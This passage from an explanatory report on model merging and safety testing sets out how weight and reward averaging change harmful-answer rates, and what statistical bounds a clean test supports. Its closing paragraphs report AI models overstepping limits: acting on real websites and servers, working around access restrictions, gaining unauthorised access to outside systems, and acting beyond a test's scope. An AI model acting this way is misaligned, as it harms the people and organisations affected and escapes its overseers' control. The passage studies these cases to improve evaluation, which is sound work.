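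The contradictory case may be the most relevant to alignment. When someone asks for help with a crime, a model trained only for helpfulness should answer, while one trained only for harmlessness should refuse. If the theorem applied here, no coefficient would satisfy both goals on such requests. The developer would have to decide which goal takes priority, as with the "safe-first" rule in joint training.

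### Averaged weights do not average behaviour

It is tempting to assume that a merge of two models will be about as safe as their average. One way of combining models does guarantee this. If a system picks one of two models at random for each prompt, its rate of harmful answers and its expected reward are exactly the averages of theirs. Averaging the rewards before training gives something different. From the formula for π*, the optimum for the average of two rewards is proportional to the square root of the product of the two separate optima:

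π_avg(y|x) ∝ √( π₁(y|x) · π₂(y|x) )

Suppose one model gives a harmful answer with probability 1.8%, another does so with probability 50%, and both otherwise refuse. Picking one of them at random gives a harmful answer 25.9% of the time, compared with 11.9% at the optimum of training on the average reward.

Averaging the weights guarantees neither figure. In the earlier two-weight network, let the output w₁·w₂ be the refusal's lead over the harmful answer. A model with weights (2, 2) has a lead of 4 and answers harmfully 1.8% of the time, as does a model with weights (−2, −2). Their average is (0, 0), which has no lead and answers harmfully half the time. If the second model has weights (4, 1) instead, its lead is still 4, but the average is (3, 1.5), with a lead of 4.5 and a harmful rate of 1.1%. Knowing exactly how two models behave on every prompt is therefore not enough to predict how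 their merge will behave.

A shared ancestor makes differences as large as (2, 2) and (−2, −2) unlikely, but does not rule them out. Likewise, Rame and colleagues hypothesized that averaged weights earn at least the average reward, and they supported this with experiments but did not prove it.

The nearest thing to a general guarantee concerns the loss. In the bound that Song and Zheng give for two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the averaged model's loss exceeds the average of their losses by at most

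(K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. Together with the earlier bound for SFT, this could in principle limit harmful answers. If both models had a loss of 0.02 on refusals and the expression came to 0.05, the merged model's loss would be at most 0.07 and its rate of harmful answers at most 6.8%. In practice nobody knows K for a large model. Establishing it would require a limit on the curvature at every point between the two models, and it is much easier to measure the merged model's loss directly.

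### What a clean test allows

A test is therefore the main source of assurance for all three methods. Suppose a model answers n randomly chosen prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures on 200 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. A model that fails more often than that would fail at least once in over 95% of such tests. A service that receives 100,000 prompts of this kind could still produce about 1,500 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million prompts without a failure. A single failure in 200 prompts raises the bound to 2.35%.

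Two hundred clean answers justify the same bound for an SFT model, an RLHF model and a model with a chat vector, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the developer made the model. The bound applies only to the exact weights tested.

The bound is weaker when developers use the same test prompts to choose a model. If 20 merges with different coefficients each have a true failure rate of 1.5%, each has a 5% chance of showing no failures on 200 prompts. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one merge shows no failures. The risk is particularly relevant to weight arithmetic because making another merge takes almost no time, but it also applies when developers choose among many RLHF checkpoints. Developers can test the chosen model on fresh prompts or use a stricter significance threshold. With 20 candidates and 200 prompts, a threshold of 0.25% instead of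 5% gives a bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 1.9% even when the judge flags none of 200 answers.

The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test. Puri and Prakash found no misaligned answers among 800 from the language models they trained with DPO on harmful advice. If the 800 prompts had been independent, this would limit the rate of misaligned answers to 0.4%. But the answers came from only eight general questions, so the result covers little beyond those eight. When the Llama model trained this way was tested on pairs of answers to ordinary requests for advice, it gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 67 to 71% of pairs, up from 25%. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for prompts that fail instead of choosing at random.

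Such conditions can differ greatly from an ordinary test of refusals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes recent cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company found little real-world harm in these cases. A list of harmful requests would not have revealed this behaviour, because it arose while the model was using tools to carry out a task.

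The failure rate can also be high in one setting and too low to notice elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be between about 10% and 36%.

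Finding rare failures requires much larger searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a configuration error connected a supposedly offline test to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so a rate of four in 481 million would greatly understate the danger.
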